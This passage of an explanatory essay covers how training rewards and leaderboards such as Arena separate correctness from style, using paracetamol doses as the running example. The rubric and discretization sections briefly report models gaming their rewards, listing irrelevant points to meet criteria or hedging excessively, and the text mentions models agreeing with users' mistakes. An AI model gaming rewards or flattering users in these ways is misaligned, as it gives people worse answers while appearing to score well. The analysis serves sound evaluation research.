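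| Whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group apparently fell back on their own opinions, so asking raters to "judge accuracy" without further guidance may yield little more than their impressions. For the dose, raters could follow a rule: check each figure against the official leaflet, mark the answer wrong if they differ, and mark it "unsure" if the leaflet doesn't give the figure. High agreement would still show only that raters had applied the same rule, because they could all agree on a wrong maximum if the guidelines gave one.

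The developer should ask raters for their own reactions to style and keep every answer. If raters disagree about the dose, someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear.

It is also better to put the two questions to different people, since a pleasing style can make errors harder to notice. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) recommends separate sessions or specialist panels for a similar reason. Its panel scored ten software products on nine qualities, and the scores were so closely correlated that they measured little more than one thing.

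### Telling raters to focus on substance

In Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters chose the better answer overall from each pair in HelpSteer2 and explained their choices in writing. The guidelines put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and reserved "slightly better" for differences that were minor or a matter of personal preference.

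A language model then classified 61.4% of the written reasons as discussing correctness or completeness and only 5.9% as discussing style, which the researchers took as a sign that their guidance had worked.

That 5.9% covers only ten qualities of manner, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive. Length, which isn't one of them, came up in 23.6% of the reasons. There was no comparison group without the guidance. Stated reasons can also miss real influences. A rater may not realise that a confident tone made an answer seem correct, or may realise it but leave it out, having just read that other things matter more.

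The process also discarded information about taste. Nvidia didn't let raters call a tie and instructed them to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal, so some labels reflect Nvidia's taste instead of the rater's. Nvidia then dropped the 22% of samples where opposing preferences averaged out to about zero, for example when two raters slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. This makes sense for a reward model meant to measure substance, but it means the data can't show how users differ over style.

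### Adding the scores or using a gate

If an answer has separate scores for correctness and style, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 1, the weights could be 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for style. An alternative is a gate, which counts style only if correctness reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.

| | Correctness | Style | Weighted sum | With the gate |
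| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sounder answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weaker answer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The weaker answer gets the higher weighted sum, even though correctness has more than twice the weight of style. Raising the weight on correctness above 0.8 would rank this pair correctly. But as long as style has any weight, a big enough advantage in style can make up for a small enough loss of correctness.

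Weights can also fail because some rewards are easier to learn than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to keep their answers short, which at first made them get fewer problems right. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit.

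The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, though it had been 85.6% before this training. On an easier set of problems, accuracy stayed at 93.9%. A program can check a maths answer almost perfectly, so restricting the reward this way would probably work less well for medical advice.

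When the correctness score is unreliable, answers near the threshold can land on the wrong side of it. Suppose the score's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer with a true score of 0.45 will then pass the 0.5 threshold about 31% of the time, and if its style score is 0.9, passing adds 0.27 to its reward. An answer with a true score of 0.55 will fail about as often. These errors may not balance out. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a gate let more responses through with an LLM judge's scores than with reference scores.

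A stricter gate gives no reward below the threshold. It treats a correctness score of 0.45 the same as 0.05, so a model that fails every attempt at a hard question gets no credit for coming close. The gate in the table avoids this by still rewarding correctness below the threshold and withholding only the reward for style.

Neither gate prevents style from outweighing correctness above the threshold. An answer with 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for style gets 0.69, while an answer with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for style gets only 0.66. To prevent this, the developer could use style only to break ties in correctness. But reward models give scores with many decimal places, so two answers almost never tie.

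### Equal rewards for equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many answers should receive equal scores. For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to the men's singles champion and −19.3 to one of the men's doubles champions. It gave a slightly higher score than that, −18.8, to a player who hadn't won anything there that year.

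Training pushes an assistant towards whatever scores higher, even if the difference means nothing. The researchers call this sensitivity to meaningless differences "oversensitivity", and reduce it without retraining the reward model:

1. Score each answer four times, randomly switching off about 2% of the reward model's units each time. The spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of their uncertainty.
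2. For each pair of answers, estimate the probability that their rewards are within a chosen distance of each other.
3. Group the answers so that this probability is high for every pair in a group.
4. Give every answer in a group the same whole-number reward, with higher numbers for groups that scored higher on average.

The test used prompts with several right answers, and two rewards counted as equal if the gap between them was small compared with the spread for that prompt. GRM, another reward model, gave equal rewards to equally good answers 41.4% of the time before the change and 78.5% after it. But the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer above the wrong one fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. For Skywork V1, both changes were smaller. However, the share of prompts on which every right answer beat every wrong one fell from 99.0% to 74.5%, because the method sometimes put right and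 wrong answers in the same group. For drug doses, treating equally good answers more equally would not justify these errors, so a developer should check the facts separately before grouping answers.

Another experiment tested what happens when a reward model learns a minor preference about style. In 80% of its training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one hedged more. An assistant trained on the raw rewards hedged more and more and got worse at the task. Its answer to a riddle went from "most likely a Casino" to a string of phrases containing "possibly". An assistant trained on grouped rewards hedged less and stayed good at following instructions.

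The researchers also trained a Llama model with four existing reward models and tested it on maths and instruction following. Grouping the rewards clearly improved results in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. But each comparison used only three training runs, so even a large loss might not count as significant. In one case, average accuracy on a maths test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run went badly wrong.

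Ties in the shared reward are useful for an assistant with style settings. If two answers are equally correct and complete, there is no reason to give either a higher shared reward, and the user's chosen style can determine which is preferred.

### Do the separate scores measure different things?

A reward model can score several attributes instead of one. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with separate outputs for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It scored 92.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for a version that predicted only helpfulness. Scoring the attributes separately seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, although the researchers chose the weights for the five attributes by trying combinations on RewardBench, which inflates the 92.4.

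Giving a reward model information about style doesn't by itself separate style from substance. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models information about each answer, including its length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal. The models got better at predicting people's choices, but they still produced a single score, so any preference for length remained mixed in with everything else.

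Scores with different names can also measure much the same thing. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and told them not to mix the criteria. The scores for most pairs of criteria still had correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but it had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts. Scoring each criterion in a separate request changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of the models mostly the same.

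These judges were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may do better. A high correlation doesn't prove that a judge confused two criteria, because better models may be both more accurate and better at writing. A developer could test for confusion by changing only the dose in an answer to see whether the style score changes, then changing only the layout of the original answer to see whether the correctness score changes.

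### Rubrics

Developers increasingly use rubrics, with points for each criterion, to reward answers that a program can't check. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points available

This is a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that two answers with the same total get the same reward, whichever criteria they met. If the correct daily maximum is worth three points, and a friendly opening, short sentences and a clear layout are worth one each, an answer that gives the wrong maximum can make up the lost points by being pleasant to read.

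Style can also suffer under a single reward. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small Qwen model with rubrics and sorted the criteria for chat into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising, but the communication style score stalled and the conciseness score fell. The model had learned to list irrelevant or repetitive points that might meet more criteria. When the researchers statistically removed the overlap between groups, factual reliability also declined.

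One solution is to compare answers within each group of criteria first, then give every group equal weight, so that a group with many criteria can't dominate. Late in training, this raised the average score on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5, and on a set of hard science questions from 40.7 to 49.7. On medical questions, where the groups were already more balanced, it did about as well as randomly leaving out some of the criteria.

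Equal weights ensure that conciseness counts in a rubric, but they also let good style compensate for factual errors. A better design would keep the separate comparisons and put a gate on the criteria for serious errors. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) notes that some rubrics already use gates or penalties.

### When a short answer would leave out a warning

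Suppose a parent asks for a child's dose of paracetamol "in one sentence", and the best single-sentence answer has no room for a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol. The developer needs a rule for whether that answer or a longer one with the warning should get the higher reward.

| Rule | Drawback |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the length request, even if the warning has to go | The child could get a double dose |
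| Prefer the most complete answer | The request for brevity has no effect |
| Give the dose and offer to say more about safety | The parent may not take up the offer |
| Require the warning, then prefer the shortest answer that includes it | Somebody has to decide which warnings are vital |

The *HelpSteer2-Preference* guidelines are closer to the first rule. They rank following the prompt's requests above correctness, and a missing warning counts against correctness because it makes the answer incomplete. Nvidia wrote the guidelines for general use rather than for this conflict, but a rater who applied them literally could choose the answer without the warning.

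The last rule seems best when leaving out the warning could cause serious harm. The developer can implement it by rewarding brevity only if the answer includes the warning.

A pharmacist could write the list of vital warnings before seeing any answers, so that it doesn't grow until every answer is long. The list should include only warnings about serious harm that the reader might not foresee. The gate should also check what the parent already knows. If the parent mentions that the child has had no other medicine containing paracetamol and won't be given any, the answer can omit the warning and fit in one sentence.

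## How should evaluations score the two kinds of quality?

A training reward can put correctness ahead of style, but people choosing between finished assistants usually see a single score. The best-known source of such scores is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where a user sends a prompt to two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. Like other overall ratings, a vote doesn't show whether style or substance decided it.

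### Adjusting votes for style

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, introduced a partial solution called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' scores. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ measures how much that difference sways voters. A regression estimates every β and γ together. Ranking models by β alone therefore compares them with every style difference set to zero.

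The length difference is relative to the combined length of the two answers:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The researchers also put the features on a common scale to make the coefficients comparable. They cite a precedent from earlier in 2024, length-controlled AlpacaEval, which uses a regression to correct for an LLM judge's preference for long answers.

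In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression. The last column of the table shows how often a model would beat an equally good one if its answers were ahead by one unit on a given feature. With the usual scaling, one unit is one standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
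| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | 49.9% |

Length matters far more than the rest and can by itself reverse the order of two models. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 55% of votes, and its answers are always one unit longer. A 55% win rate is a lead of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The extra unit of length adds 0.24, so without it the wordy model would be 0.04 behind and the terse one would win about 51% of the time.

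When Li and colleagues first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. In the 2025 analysis, which also adjusted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that collects votes inside a chat application and adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Together, the adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Claude Opus 4 from sixth to third. Voters tended to favour answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

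Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the Search leaderboard has shown the ranking without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

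These adjustments matter because the leading models' scores are so close. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena (2026) text leaderboard with 1,527 points, only 26 more than the tenth-place model. On the usual Elo scale, a length coefficient of 0.24 makes a one-unit difference in length worth about 41 points. But that coefficient is from 2025, and the leading models' answers probably differ in length by less than one unit on average.

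### What style control can't separate

Style control relies on observational data, since nobody assigned answer lengths at random. Li and colleagues point out that a worked explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If one model always warns parents about other medicines that contain paracetamol, its answers will also be longer. Parents may vote for them because of the warning, but the regression can attribute some of those votes to length and lower the model's score.

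*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM judge rewards length itself. GPT-4 compared its own normal answers with altered versions. Answers repeated three times, which were much longer but had no new information, lost more often than they won. Answers padded with loosely related material also did badly. The normal answers lost to more detailed ones and beat concise ones. This suggests that the judge mainly rewarded extra information, although GPT-4 was judging its own writing and people may judge differently.

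Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids estimating the effect of length, but it gives a long answer no credit for information that a short one would leave out.

The coefficients are also averages, so they can hide divided tastes. Suppose half of voters choose the answer with more emojis 70% of the time, and the other half choose it 30% of the time. Their votes cancel out and the coefficient is zero, although everyone has a preference. So the tiny coefficient for emojis in the table doesn't show that voters are indifferent to them.

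The effect of a style can also depend on the request. In Chen and colleagues' data, very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but very negative replies beat mildly negative ones in 65%. The researchers think the second result is probably because some users had asked for a roast. These win rates don't account for other differences between the answers.

Even a perfect adjustment for style would remove something users value. Someone choosing an assistant for everyday questions will read its answers with their usual length and layout, so the unadjusted ranking may be a better guide to which one they will enjoy. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who can change the style, but neither ranking measures correctness.

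### A model tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results, said it would add the public version of Maverick, and updated its policies.

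Giving a model a style that people like is fine, but readers of the leaderboard could take the experimental model's rank as evidence about the version Meta had released to the public. The experimental model also dropped when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style, tone and emojis, which suggests that its rank was partly due to presentation.

Style control only partly protects against this kind of tuning. A developer who knows which features a leaderboard adjusts for can tune for others. For example, Chen and colleagues' regression has no feature that measures whether a model agrees with the user's mistakes.

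### How LLM judges handle divided opinions

Many benchmarks use an LLM judge instead of voters, which is cheaper, but the judge can pick a clear winner where people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers that several people had already judged. They used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, and recorded how often the judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

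| Raters' opinions | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters were divided as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when raters were divided, but not when those on both sides had significant preferences. It did call more ties when raters had called them, so it could to some extent recognise when two answers were similarly good.

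Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. That would be fairer than consistently backing one side, but it would hide whether people disagree or have no preference. A judge that estimated what share of people would choose each answer would be more informative, and developers could check its estimates against real votes.

When one answer in a divided pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Among refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and usually rejected those that just said the model couldn't comply.

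The judge scored answers to ambiguous prompts higher on average when they covered several interpretations (8.48 out of 10) than when they asked for clarification (6.94). A model that responds to "What's the most she can have?" by asking the child's age could therefore score lower than one that lists doses for several ages. Either response may be reasonable, but a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to make the model ask fewer questions.

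Zhang and colleagues read the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real requests, and found the same tendencies there. When some answers complied and others refused, the complying answer always won under WildBench's own judging method. Answers that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

### Should benchmarks drop divided items?

Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks of general capability use only items on which people largely agree. They suggest using a distributional reward model to find divisive prompts, so that benchmark creators can examine or remove them. A model would then not lose points for choosing the less popular of two reasonable styles.

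However, some items that divide raters test substance. In HelpSteer2, 24% of all pairs were diverging, and errors contributed to 24% of the diverging pairs that the researchers sampled. Dropping every diverging pair from a set of 1,000 pairs would therefore remove about 58 in which an error contributed to the disagreement. Often these are errors that some raters missed, so a benchmark without them would be easier and would be a weaker test of whether a model makes convincing mistakes.

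Dropping items because raters disagree about refusals causes a similar problem. If a request could help somebody hurt other people, the benchmark should test whether the model refuses, even if raters are divided. The detector would also remove many items by mistake, since the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested were only modestly good at finding pairs of responses that divide raters.

Sorting the response pairs that people disagree about is better than discarding them all. Evaluators can first settle the disagreements that involve errors, ambiguous prompts or refusals. The pairs that still divide people mainly because of taste shouldn't affect a capability score, but a developer needs them to measure taste.

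### Measuring taste directly

Evaluations can measure taste by comparing answers that are equally sound. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) does this for creative writing with WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. An automated filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't very different.

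Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning first did better, averaging about 65% across the two languages. (The paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the best of the three on English texts.)

This suggests that a reward model can be good at spotting errors and still be poor at predicting which stories people enjoy. But the 52.7% is uncertain, because the paper lists identical English scores for two reward models in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. The paper also matched texts only loosely on length. Among the English pairs, the preferred texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

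WritingPreferenceBench also leaves out much of the variation in personal taste. It keeps only the pairs on which most annotators agreed, so it measures whether a model shares the taste of a small group of trained readers. A reader who prefers a predictable detective story to an original one would count as wrong.

Another approach is to let each user set the criteria. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a leaderboard built from 522 real prompts on subjective topics. A user picks the topics they care about and describes what they want from an answer, such as "concise and direct". A reward model evaluates every model's answers by those criteria, and the leaderboard ranks the models by how often they beat a fixed baseline model.

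Asking for long answers instead of short ones almost reversed the ranking of models. More than nine in ten pairs swapped order (Kendall's tau = −0.83), so no single model was best for people with different tastes in length.

The reversal shows that the leaderboard responds to the user's criteria, but not that users would like the models it recommends. GPT-4o generated the criteria used to train the reward model by reading pairs of answers and suggesting why somebody might prefer each one. The prompts didn't require technical accuracy. That choice is sensible, because a user who cares only about brevity shouldn't be able to move a model that gives wrong doses to the top of the leaderboard.

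Leaderboards can also break down results by group. Scale AI has the information to do this for SEAL Showdown. About 32% of its users are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and 89% have been to college or university. The overall ranking reflects the tastes of this mix, and older users or those with less education might rank the models differently. The technical report doesn't give separate rankings for these groups.

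Rankings from small groups would also be imprecise. For example, 5.1% of users have a high school education or less. If they vote as often as everyone else, the margins of error in their ranking would be about 4.4 times as wide, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. The margins on the top two models' scores would grow from about 8 points to about 35, which is more than the 19 points between the models.

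Even a precise demographic breakdown would help little in predicting what an individual wants from an assistant, since people in the same group often want different things. It may be more useful to group voters by their stated preferences, such as for short or long answers, and publish a ranking for each group.

### What to report

Substance and taste need different kinds of results. The table uses invented figures to show what a developer might publish about an assistant that answers questions about medicines.

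| What the developer measures | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correct doses | 94% of 500 questions, give or take 2.1 percentage points |
| Preferred length, when both answers have the same key facts | 55% short, 30% long, 15% no preference |
| Keeping to two sentences on request | 88% of answers |
| Correct doses in each style | 94% default, 93% short, 89% friendly |

Accuracy is a single rate because everyone needs the right dose. The margin of error comes from a standard formula:

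margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The margin covers only chance differences in which questions were in the test, not mistakes in the answer key. The developer should also list dangerous errors separately, because a rate of 94% doesn't show whether the other 6% were slightly low doses or overdoses.

The developer should publish the whole distribution of length preferences. Reporting only that more raters prefer short answers would hide the 30% who prefer long ones. Asking raters how strongly they feel would also show whether the default disappoints the minority or drives them away.

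The developer should also measure how reliably the model follows requests about style. The measure should count answers that were right the first time as well as those the model fixed after a complaint. Arena corrected its Steerability score for AI agents in September 2026 because the old version counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so models got no credit for rarely making mistakes.

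In the last row of the table, the friendly style is five points less accurate than the default. With 500 questions in each style, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A leaderboard based on votes could still rank the friendly version higher if users enjoyed its answers.
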